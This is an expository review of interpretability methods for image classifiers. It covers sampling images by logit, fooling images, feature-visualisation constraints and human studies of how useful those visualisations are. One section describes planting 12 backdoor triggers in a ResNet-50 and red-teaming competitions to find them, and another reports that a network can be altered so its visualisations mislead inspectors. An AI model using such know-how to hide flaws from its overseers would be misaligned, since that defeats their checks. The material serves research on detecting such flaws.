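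The check also doesn't use the network, so it would have given the same numbers for a network that had learned a completely different rule. Closeness to zeros cannot explain why noise gets a more extreme logit than the zeros themselves. The conjecture could still be right in a looser sense, if the network measures similarity in some other way, but these distances provide almost no evidence for it.

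Total brightness is a simpler explanation, though Liu and colleagues did not test it. A 1 usually takes less ink than a 0, so a network could separate many of them by how dark the image is. Suppose zeros average 17% of full brightness and ones 8%, and the network calculates

$z = 150 \times (0.125 - b)$

where $b$ is the average brightness of the image. This invented rule gives a typical 1 a logit of about 7, a typical 0 about −7, noise about −56 and a completely black image about 19. That is remarkably close to the range of −55 to 18 that the sampler covered, and it explains why noise scores below every real 0: noise is much brighter than any digit.

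But the rule also predicts that a white image would score −131 and that about half of all noise images would score below −56. The reported distribution peaks at its lower edge, with little below the peak. Either the sampler missed the low-scoring images or the network's score depends on more than brightness.

Another possibility is that the network learned to count exactly black pixels, since exact black is by far the most common value in the training digits. Before its two main layers of filters, the network replaces each pixel with 256 on/off inputs, one per brightness level, and an extra layer condenses these into three maps. The network therefore has separate weights for "exactly black" and "almost black", and the design does not build in any similarity between the two. A noise image has about three exactly black pixels out of 784, close to the minimum of zero. Counting them would put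 noise near the bottom of the range, as observed, and backgrounds would turn black as the logit rose. ResNet-18 has the same kind of input layer, which could be why its images showed similar patterns.

The network could also be counting small patterns almost regardless of their position. Static contains edges in every direction, including the horizontal and curved ones that are common in zeros and rare in ones. If so, blackening an area raises the logit by removing these edges, and the word "background" is misleading because an image of static has no object in the foreground.

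Two edits to real digits would help separate these explanations. Shuffling a digit's pixels keeps its total brightness and number of black pixels the same but destroys its small patterns, so a large change in the logit would mean that arrangement matters. Changing every pixel value of 0 to 1 makes no visible difference and raises the average brightness by less than half a percent, but it leaves no exactly black pixels. If the logit then dropped toward −55, total brightness could not be the reason. Neither edit is conclusive alone, because the small patterns the network detects may also depend on exactly black pixels. But if shuffling barely changed the logit and changing 0 to 1 changed it a lot, the network would almost certainly be counting black pixels.

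### Turning ratings into precision and recall

Looking for patterns by eye gives a description but no measure of how well a network's labels match what people see. Liu and colleagues propose such a measure, called OmniInput. The first version of the paper *OmniInput*, from December 2023, contains the results for digits. In the 2025 journal version, Liu, Li and colleagues apply the method to language models such as GPT2 and to computer vision models.

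The method starts with sampled images from each bin and an estimate of how many images the bin contains. People then rate each sampled image from 0 to 1 according to how well it fits the intended class. The average rating in a bin, $r(z)$, estimates the share of its images that really belong to the class. If the network labels every image with a logit of at least $\lambda$ as "1", its precision is the share of these images that people would accept as a 1:

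$\text{precision}_\lambda = \frac{\sum_{z \ge \lambda} r(z)\,\rho(z)}{\sum_{z \ge \lambda} \rho(z)}$

where $\rho(z)$ is the number of images in the bin. Recall is the share of all the images people would call a 1 that the network accepts. Nobody knows how many such images exist, but the number is the same at every threshold, so recall is proportional to the numerator.

Because of the weighting, the most crowded bin usually decides the result. Suppose there are only two bins above the threshold. One contains 1,000 images with high logits, which people rate 0.9 on average. The other contains a million images with lower logits, rated 0.02. The precision is

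$\frac{0.9 \times 1{,}000 + 0.02 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}001{,}000} = \frac{20{,}900}{1{,}001{,}000} \approx 0.021$

The plain average of the two ratings, 0.46, would be badly misleading. Raising the network's threshold to accept only the smaller bin would increase precision to 0.9 but lose 20,000 of the 20,900 good images.

The counts in real networks are far more uneven than this. If the count falls steeply from one bin to the next, the precision at any threshold is almost exactly the rating of the lowest bin that the network accepts. Precision is therefore fairly robust to errors in the counts, because the sampler only has to identify the fullest bin. For the same reason, the calculation adds little to a plain list of ratings by bin.

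Recall is much harder to estimate, because a crowded bin can be rated zero and still contain good images. Suppose the true share of good images in the larger bin were 0.001 instead of 0.02. People who rated 200 images from it would find no good ones about 82% of the time and would conclude that it contributed nothing, even though it would contain 1,000 good images, more than the 900 in the smaller bin.

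Comparing the recall of two models also requires a common scale. In a later version of the same study, the researchers count how many of each model's samples are inputs that both models accept. In their example, one model accepts 500 inputs, another accepts 200, and they share 100. A sample of 50 from the first model should contain about 10 shared inputs, and a sample of 50 from the second about 25. Dividing 50 by each number gives 5 and 2, which matches the true ratio of 500 to 200. The method fails if the shared inputs are too rare to appear in either sample, which could easily happen with two image networks that each accept their own kind of static.

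### Four networks with similar test results

Liu and colleagues compared the convolutional network with three others. The first was a multilayer perceptron with a single hidden layer, in which each unit has its own weight for every pixel. The second was a ResNet trained with added noise. The third was a generative ResNet, which learned what ones look like without learning to separate them from zeros. Three people rated the images.

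The percentages in the table are the chance that a real 1 gets a higher logit than an image from the comparison set.

| Network | Against zeros | Against clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Sampled images at high logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 99.76% | 99.88% | Black backgrounds, no digit |
| Multilayer perceptron | 100.00% | 99.93% | Inverted zeros |
| ResNet with added noise | 100.00% | 99.91% | Noisy ones |
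| Generative ResNet | 99.99% | 100.00% | Ones |

The networks score almost the same on these tests, but their sampled images differ noticeably. Scores were clearly lower on only one conventional test, at 92% to 95%. It used QMNIST, Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction of MNIST. The lower scores are probably an artefact, because QMNIST contains its own images of ones, which seem to have counted as wrong answers. If these make up 11% of the set, even a perfect detector of ones would score only about 94%.

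The multilayer perceptron has a separate weight for each pixel, so it can lower its score for "1" when there is ink where a 0 usually has its ring. An image without ink there looks like a 0 with light and dark swapped, which fits the images sampled from this network. The convolutional network's score cannot easily depend on a ring in a fixed place, and its images showed no such shape. This difference is some evidence that the images reflect what each network computes and are not just artifacts of the sampler.

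The results for the two ResNets suggest that training affects whether high-scoring images look like digits, but the networks differ in more than one way. A cleaner comparison would use an ordinary ResNet and one that differs only in having added noise.

Liu and colleagues think digits are missing from the convolutional network's images because static vastly outnumbers recognisable images in the sampled bins, not because their sampler failed. Recognisable images must exist in those bins, since real digits get the same logits. The sampler did return recognisable digits for other networks, which shows that it can find them when they are common enough. This control isn't perfect, because a sampler can work well on one network and get stuck on another. The case is stronger for CIFAR-10 photographs, where a standard sampler and their own found the same kinds of pattern.

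For the CIFAR-10 network, the researchers followed the logarithm of a class's probability, which is 0 when the network is certain. Static is rare at the logits of real ones in the convolutional digit network, but in the CIFAR-10 network it was common even where the network was almost certain of a class. People could recognise none of these images, so the estimated precision was 0. A network for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, showed the same trend. The counts for CIFAR-10 had not converged, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

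Having people rate hundreds of images takes time, so the researchers tried an automatic score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares a set of images with real ones using the internal activity of a network trained on photographs, and lower values should mean better images. For the multilayer perceptron, people gave an average rating of 0.73 at a logit of 17, 0.48 at 14, and about 0.2 at −22. The FID was 434 at 17, 431 at 14, and 405 at −22, so it improved as people's ratings got worse.

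The perceptron's high ratings for inverted zeros may be because the bright area inside the dark ring looked like the stroke of a 1. All the FID values were far higher than the 11.83 that Booth and colleagues reported for their sharper digit generator. They probably reflected mostly the static, which is present at every logit, and hardly at all the faint shapes that people noticed. The FID therefore can't replace human raters here, though a score designed for noisy digits might do better.

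### Should every possible image count equally?

All these results weight every possible image equally. Liu and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that models open to the public can receive almost any input, and that the makers of a fixed test set can introduce their own biases. Equal weighting has exposed behaviour that conventional tests miss, such as the convolutional network's extreme confidence about static.

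In a sorting office, however, nearly every input is a digit. Suppose a digit reader receives 499 zeros, 500 ones and one image of static. It labels every digit correctly but labels the static "0". Its precision for "0" is 499/500, or 99.8%. If every possible image counts equally, the same network's precision for "0" is close to zero.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) therefore weights inputs by an operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in actual use. This is better for estimating how often a classifier will fail, but the profile is hard to build. Building one accurately for high-dimensional inputs such as images is an open problem, according to the paper. The paper divides the input space into small regions and assumes that all inputs within a region are equally likely. Equal weighting is easier to defend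 within a small region because the images there resemble one another.

Liu and colleagues concede that poor results on unfamiliar inputs are understandable. A classifier learns to choose between classes for inputs like its training data, not to judge whether an input is plausible. A network with only two labels has no output for "neither", so it must assign one of them to static. Low precision over the whole input space is therefore mostly evidence that the network cannot reject static, and says little about how it classifies real digits. The measure also favours networks whose training included noise, since most of the images it is based on are noise.

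The researchers themselves use knowledge about likely inputs when they have it. For their sentence classifier, they examined inputs of 66 tokens (words or pieces of words), the longest in its dataset, and inputs of 10 tokens, because typical sentences are about that long.

Equal weighting also depends on how a computer stores the images, so it is less neutral than it sounds. If each pixel has 256 levels, about 1 in 256 pixels of a typical image is exactly black. If each pixel can only be black or white, about half are. Both kinds of image look like static to a person, but a network that counts exactly black pixels would give them very different logits.

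## Images optimised to raise an output, and what people learn from them

Sampling returns images typical of a given score, and for many networks these look like static. Feature visualisation instead searches for a single image with an extremely high score, usually with extra rules to keep it legible.

### Following the gradient

The search starts from random noise and moves the whole image a small step along the score's gradient, many times over. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step as

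$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$

where $f(x)$ is a logit or the activity of a unit inside the network, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The search ends at a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, so different starting noise can lead to different pictures.

Most versions also subtract a penalty for images that look unnatural. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) gives the general objective:

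$x^* = \arg\max_x\; f(x) - \lambda R(x)$

Here $R(x)$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its strength.

For a linear classifier, the search produces a picture of the weights. The logit is $w \cdot x$, so its gradient is $w$ at every image. Without a penalty, $T$ steps with step size $\eta$ turn the starting noise $x_0$ into $x_0 + T\eta w$. The noise stays the same size while the second term grows, so the image looks more and more like the weights. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared pixel values, where 0 is mid-grey, the search stops at $w/(2\lambda)$, which is also a scaled copy of the weights. A classification image approaches the same picture after many thousands of noise images. In this case, a researcher could learn just as much by reading the weights directly.

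An optimised image can lose information about the weights. If the only rule is that pixels must stay between black and white, every pixel with a positive weight ends up white and every one with a negative weight ends up black, so a weight of 0.001 looks as important as a weight of 1.

In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image, so the search can in principle reveal patterns that the network builds up over several layers. Without constraints, though, it usually produces fine-grained noise, because the effects of many tiny changes add up. Suppose that changing any one of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the logit by 0.0001. Changing all of them would then raise it by about 15, and a person would hardly see the difference.

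### Unrecognisable images with near-certain labels

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that images can score highly without resembling anything a person recognises. They made most of their images with an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. Their program kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class, altered a copy of one chosen at random, and used the copy to replace the stored image for any class in which it scored higher. In one version each pixel changed independently, and in the other a small network computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition.

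Both versions produced unrecognisable images that a LeNet with a 0.94% error rate on MNIST test digits assigned to a digit with 99.99% confidence. The first version needed fewer than 50 rounds to do this for every digit. AlexNet was harder to fool with independent pixels. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was only 21.59%, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. The median was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds with the coordinate network.

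Images labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half. An image labelled "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence. The researchers concluded that the networks respond more to small and medium-sized features than to the overall structure of an object. The drops in confidence were small, but the conclusion fits the small convolutional networks described earlier, which can add up local patterns wherever they occur.

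Nguyen and colleagues attribute the high confidence to how a classifier divides the input space. It has to assign every possible image to some class, so the region for "lion" can be far larger than the part that contains photographs of lions. Images deep inside that region can get extreme scores without resembling a lion.

They also tried to fix the problem by retraining the networks with an extra class for fooling images. On MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. On ImageNet, the median confidence for new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable images made with coordinate networks into the fooling class, so it had partly learned to detect how the images were made.

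Gradient ascent produced a third kind of fooling image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman had used it a year earlier, with a penalty on large pixel values, and obtained pictures with dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure and got mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. A stronger penalty made the images more recognisable but slightly lowered the confidence. Getting a recognisable picture therefore requires restricting the search, because the images the network scored highest were less recognisable.

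### What each constraint adds to the picture

The linear classifier is useful again here because the correct picture is a copy of $w$, and any difference from that copy comes from the constraint.

*SALVE* (2025) combines the penalty on large pixel values with one on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}} |x_i - x_j|$

If this penalty has strength $\lambda$, a checkerboard of single pixels appears in the image only if its weights are larger than $4\lambda$, while a solid 10 by 10 block needs weights only a tenth as large. The penalty therefore favours broad shapes, even when the classifier relies just as much on fine texture.

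*SALVE* also transforms the image at random before each step. For a linear classifier, random shifts replace the weights with an average of shifted copies, which blurs the picture. Suppose the weights form stripes one pixel wide, alternately positive and negative, and the image shifts across them by either zero or one pixel with equal probability. The two copies cancel and the picture stays blank, although the stripes are all the classifier uses. Random shifts may still produce a picture that better describes the classifier's everyday behaviour, because a pattern that stops working when the camera moves by one pixel matters little for most photographs.

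Other constraints affect the order in which the picture develops. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) represents the image as a sum of waves and scales each wave according to how fine it is. If the coarse waves have ten times the scale of the fine ones, each step moves them 100 times as far for the same weight. The method also adds noise to every pixel and reduces it steadily to zero over 2,048 steps. Large features withstand the noise better, so they settle first. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) gets a similar effect by blurring the gradient heavily at first and less later. In a linear classifier with a penalty, the order doesn't affect the final picture if the search runs long enough, but in a deep network, the early coarse shapes influence which local maximum the search reaches.

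A newer method, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), fixes the strength of every wave in the image and changes only its phase, which determines where its crests lie. This doesn't ensure that the image looks natural, because waves with natural strengths and random phases look like clouds, not photographs. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) overstates the constraint's effect when it uses MACO to keep images within the range of natural ones. For a linear classifier, the picture that raises the output most has the phases of the weights $w$ and the fixed strengths. Two classifiers whose weights differ only in the strength of their waves would therefore get identical pictures, even if one used mainly coarse shading and the other mainly fine texture.

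Of the constraints used when optimising an image, a generator adds the most structure that doesn't come from the classifier. The search adjusts the generator's input code $z$ instead of the pixels, so it can reach only images that the generator can produce. If the generator is linear, $g(z) = Gz$, each gradient step moves the image along $GG^Tw$ instead of $w$, where $w$ is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the image. Structured noise distorts a classification image in the same way.

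The basic method has changed little in recent years. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues still use the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, with random transformations after each step, because without them the images often contain fine artefacts like those in images altered to fool a network. The choice of target has changed more. *SALVE* and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* optimise images to activate the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each number stands for a single visual pattern. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* applies the method to diffusion models, which generate images, and places the smoothness penalty on a compressed version of the image. *Back to the Baseline* uses the same kind of search for almost the opposite purpose, to find an image that gives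 the network's last layer an input of zero, so that the logits contain only that layer's constants.

### Logits and probabilities as targets

The choice between a logit and a probability also changes the picture. The gradient of the probability of class $k$ is

$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x} = p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}\right)$

where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$. The first term in the brackets raises the class's own logit. The second lowers the other logits, with the most weight on the classes that are currently most probable.

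In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient of the class-0 probability with respect to the image is $p_0(1 - p_0)(w_0 - w_1)$, where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the classes' weight vectors. Suppose class 0 is "9" and class 1 is "4", and that a vertical stroke on the right raises both logits equally while a closed top raises only the logit for "9". Optimising an image to raise the "9" logit then produces both the stroke and the closed top, while optimising it to raise the "9" probability produces only the closed top. The logit is the better target for learning what the classifier associates with a 9, and the probability or the logit difference is better for learning how it tells a 9 from a 4.

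Optimising a probability also makes the search slower. The gradient is scaled by $p_0(1 - p_0)$, which is 0.25 when the two classes are equally likely and about 0.0025 when the logit difference is 6, so the steps shrink a hundredfold. With 1,000 classes, the search can be slow from the start because every probability is close to 0.001.

Nguyen and colleagues' evolved images got low confidence for most kinds of dogs and cats, possibly because of competition between classes. ImageNet has many dog and cat classes, so an image that scored highly as one breed may have scored nearly as highly as several others, which would have held down its probability for any one of them. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the network was harder to fool about dogs and cats because it had been trained on so many images of them.

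### What people learn from the pictures

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first test of whether feature visualisations help people predict the activity of units inside a network. Researchers were already using these images widely. The test used GoogLeNet, an older photograph classifier for which researchers had developed most of the visualisation methods.

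Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it least. These were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the feature map more. One came from the top of the activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, which also varied the number of reference images.

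Synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than other participants. Results were slightly better for feature maps that the researchers chose for their clear-looking pictures than for randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant.

The comparison gives photographs one advantage, because people can match one photograph to another by its subject. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. That is reasonable, but the comparison still doesn't test the main argument for synthetic images, which is that they separate what a unit responds to from whatever usually appears with it. If a unit responds to bird feeders, a person shown photographs of hummingbirds at feeders could choose the right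 answer while believing that the unit responds to hummingbirds.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that argument directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. One square reduced the unit's activity as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit responded to a dog's eye, for example, would choose the copy in which the eye was still visible.

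The researchers assigned 50 crowd workers to each of five groups, and each worker did 18 trials. One group saw synthetic images, one saw photographs, two saw mixtures or partly blurred photographs, and one saw no reference images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task and reference images | Synthetic | Photographs | None |
|---|---|---|---|
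| Choose a photograph, nine high and nine low (first experiment) | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| The same (second experiment) | 72% | 91% | – |
| Choose a photograph, one high | 64% | 73% | – |
| Choose a covered copy, nine high | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

In the covering task, synthetic images helped people no more than photographs did, and people did only slightly better with either than with no images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was most visible gave the right answer 63% of the time. The two lead researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so lack of effort by the workers is unlikely to explain the result.

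The task may have been too hard for any reference image to help much. The two copies sometimes differed little in activity, and people did better when the difference was larger. A square of fixed size also can't cover a small or irregular feature precisely. Still, synthetic images showed no advantage in the task where their advantage should have been clearest.

### Larger networks and harder questions

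Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, reused the task of choosing between two photographs to test whether newer networks were easier to understand. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

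With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. No other network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every network, and they tended to help less for more accurate classifiers. Part of this decline could come from the visualisation method, whose settings researchers had developed mainly for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the variety of the images for each network, but did not change the other settings.

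Training a ResNet-50 to withstand small malicious changes to its input made its synthetic images much more useful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. One possible explanation is that following the ordinary network's gradient mostly produces tiny changes that people cannot see. Even for the robust network, photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images.

The researchers then made the questions about two networks harder. They replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of a unit's activity, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 others, and with correspondingly less extreme ones from the bottom. With synthetic references, accuracy fell almost to 50%. What people had learned about the images that activate a unit most strongly hardly helped them with images that activate it slightly less.

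### Answering correctly by elimination

Another weakness of the task, with either kind of reference image, is that participants can sometimes find the right answer without knowing what a unit responds to. For example, if the low-activity references all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other is probably correct.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They kept the low-activity photographs and replaced the high-activity ones with photographs from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. The replacements carry almost no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on understanding it should have scored 50%. For ResNet-50, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and compares them,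 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials.

The earlier study had reported scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the control scores, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead, and conclude that scores from different networks are not comparable without such a correction. The reversal itself depends on the type of correction. Suppose people understand a share $u$ of the trials and do as well as the control group on the rest. Their accuracy is then

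$a = u + (1 - u)\,b$

where $b$ is the control score. Solving for $u$ gives between 56% and 58% for both networks, so neither is clearly easier to understand.

Elimination doesn't explain the advantage of photographs over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage when participants saw a single high-activity image and no low-activity ones. But the low-activity images contributed to the higher scores, and three participants said those images were important to their decisions.

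Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between photographs with two tasks. In one, participants clicked the place in a new photograph where they thought a feature was. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The study covered six vision transformers and used features from sparse autoencoders. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. They scored each click against a heatmap of where the feature was active, with 50 meaning average activity and 100 the most active point.

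The median click score was 86 for ViT-B, a network trained on labelled photographs. It was about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3 and 71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP, four general-purpose networks of similar size trained on much larger collections. The order was broadly similar with a different kind of heatmap, but ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

A surer result is that people's confidence in their descriptions was a poor guide to the descriptions' quality. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, yet that network had the lowest click score, and different people's descriptions agreed least.

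Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps together, so these results don't show what the synthetic image contributed.

### Finding planted triggers

In all these tasks, people predict a unit's activity. A more practical test is whether the pictures help people find a flaw in a classifier. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted the flaws themselves, so they knew the right answers.

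A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet learned 12 triggers when its training was continued with a few altered or relabelled images. Each trigger produces a particular wrong class. Four were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network label an image "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as jaguar fur. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which could make the network label a photograph "cicada". The patches worked on 92% to 98% of test images and the objects on 31% to 43%.

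The researchers then made 100 images per trigger with each of nine methods and kept the ten that best met the method's own objective. For each method, 100 people looked at these ten images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time. They did slightly better when shown the images from all nine methods together, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method reliably revealed the style triggers.

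This experiment gives unusually direct evidence of how much constraints on the image matter, because two of the methods raised the same logit in the same classifier but represented the image differently. One represented it as a sum of waves and was among the worst methods. The other used a small network to compute pixels from their coordinates, the idea behind many of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, and was among the best. Visualising ten units that contributed strongly to the logit worked less well than visualising the logit itself, perhaps because the classifier spreads a trigger over many units and each unit also responds to other things.

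The other successful methods searched for a patch that changes the classifier's answer when pasted into a photograph. Most used an image generator, while one looked for natural images to use as patches. These methods have an advantage over raising a logit, because the photograph already contains something else and the search only has to find what changes the answer.

Casper and colleagues caution that planted triggers may be easier to find than real flaws, because the training that plants them creates strong associations. They also used only 12 triggers and had people choose from eight options, whereas someone looking for an unknown flaw has to name it without a list.

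A competition based on the benchmark ended in March 2024. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team beat the 49% record by adapting a generator to produce patches that fool the network without resembling the target class. MIT CSAIL, which hosted the competition, gave second place to a method that refines its images with a diffusion model. The style triggers remained hard to find.

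The competition also included four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), which entrants had to name without a list of options. Two teams found all four, and both compared the altered network with an ordinary one. One was the team with the record. The other produced no images, but tested the network's sensitivity to a long list of words and kept those to which an ordinary network was less sensitive. Such a comparison is very useful for finding planted triggers, but when a network picks up a flaw during its original training, there is no clean copy to compare it with.

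A third team, Tagade and Rumbelow, found three of the four triggers with a method close to ordinary feature visualisation. They used few constraints because strong ones can add sensible-looking features that the network never learned. Maximising the logit tended to hide the triggers, since the class's usual features raised it more. For example, a lawn mower raises the "lawn mower" logit more than a spoon does, so the search produces an image of a lawn mower. They switched to a target that depends on the direction of the network's response rather than its size, and optimised for a varied set of images, but the usual features still tended to dominate.

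## Where feature visualisation misdescribes a classifier

Someone can interpret an optimised image correctly and still be wrong about the classifier, because the image shows a pattern that produces an extreme output, and the classifier may handle ordinary photographs differently.

### Activity inside the network

If an optimised image shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do. An image that produces a high "cat" logit through other units is poor evidence of how the network processes those photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea as a sanity check, a simple test that a sound method should pass.

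They applied it to the class outputs of Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualisations of each with the method of Olah and colleagues. For each layer, they compared the activity that pairs of images produced, using Spearman correlation. This is 1 if two images rank the layer's values in the same order from least to most active, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. They then put the result on a scale set by photographs:

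$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{vis}}$ the average between photographs and visualisations of the same class. If these were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, $s$ would be 0.2. The value is 1 when cat visualisations resemble cat photographs as closely as cat photographs resemble each other, and 0 when they resemble cat photographs no more than photographs of other classes, such as pizza, do.

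The similarity $s$ was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

Low values in the earliest layers are not a serious problem, because units there respond to edges and textures, which can differ between a photograph and a good visualisation. The scale is also unreliable where photographs of the same class are barely more alike than other photographs, so the researchers left out a few layers in which the two averages differed by less than 0.01. Low values matter more in the middle layers, because many units there respond to parts of objects, and a useful picture of a cat should contain those parts.

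A reviewer asked whether the visualisations failed because they were unlike the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the scale with two other collections: ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs of the same classes, and NINCO, which contains only objects that are not ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other far more than the visualisations resembled photographs of their class, so this degree of unfamiliarity can't explain the result. Optimised images may be far more unusual than anything in NINCO, but that probably wouldn't make them better evidence about photographs.

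A better defence is that optimisation is supposed to remove whatever accompanies the cause. Photographs of hummingbirds share leaves and blurred backgrounds, so a picture of the beak alone would activate fewer of the same units, and lower $s$ somewhat, even if only the beak mattered. But the beak should still resemble hummingbird photographs more than a pizza does, so values near 0 in the middle layers remain hard to explain.

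The check covered one network and one visualisation method, and a visualisation could pass it and still be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass, although the cows are irrelevant to the unit. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its outputs on photographs hardly change.

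### A method that imitates the activity of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses reference photographs, such as random photographs of a class, instead of maximising the output. It records the activity they produce in each feature map of several layers, then adjusts a new image until its values, sorted by size, match those from the photographs. This discourages repetition, a common fault of optimised images. For example, if photographs of dogs produce two high values in a map that detects eyes, an image with ten eyes produces too many to match.

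The table gives the share of images that a network assigned to the intended class. The images came from a ResNet-50. CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text, served as an outside check.

| Method | ResNet-50 correct | CLIP correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of waves | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

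The first two methods produce images that raise a class's logit, but the ResNet-50 usually gave those images a different label. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features in the images, which also raise the outputs for other classes. In a study, 58 people also rated VITAL's images as better matches for class names and reference photographs, and described them in words closer to the correct class.

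These results show that the images are recognisable, but not that they are accurate. An image that reproduces the network's activity on hummingbird photographs will also reproduce activity that the "hummingbird" logit ignores. For units inside the network, VITAL reduces this problem by weighting activity by its estimated relevance to the unit, so that grass behind a bird should not appear in the picture of its beak. The main experiments don't include the check of Geirhos and colleagues. VITAL's design would partly account for a good result on that check, because the method matches activity in some of the layers that the check compares.

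### What the extremes of a function can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what we could learn from even a perfect search. Their theory treats a unit as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1. The user receives the images with the highest and lowest outputs, along with both values, and must use them to predict $f(x)$ for any new image $x$, by whatever rule they like.

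A user who always guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest outputs is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error without strong assumptions about $f$.

Suppose an image has a single pixel, and the output is 0 for black and 1 for white. One possible function stays at 0 until mid-grey and then rises in a straight line to 1. Another rises in a straight line to 1 at mid-grey and stays there. Both fit everything the user knows, but they give 0 and 1 respectively for a mid-grey pixel. Any guess at that output is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions, and the user can't tell whether the output is closer to the top or the bottom of its range.

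| What the user knows about the function | What its extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that a neural network computes it | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It consists of linear pieces | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It only rises, or only falls, as pixels get brighter | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is convex (it curves upward like a bowl) | No error limit below a quarter of the range |
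| It cannot change faster than a known rate | Useful predictions only if the rate is low |
| It is linear, with several pixels | No useful prediction in some cases |
| It is linear with one pixel, or constant | Exact predictions |

Many ordinary networks only multiply, add, and replace negative numbers with zero, so they compute functions made of linear pieces. Both functions in the example are made of linear pieces, so such a network could compute either one.

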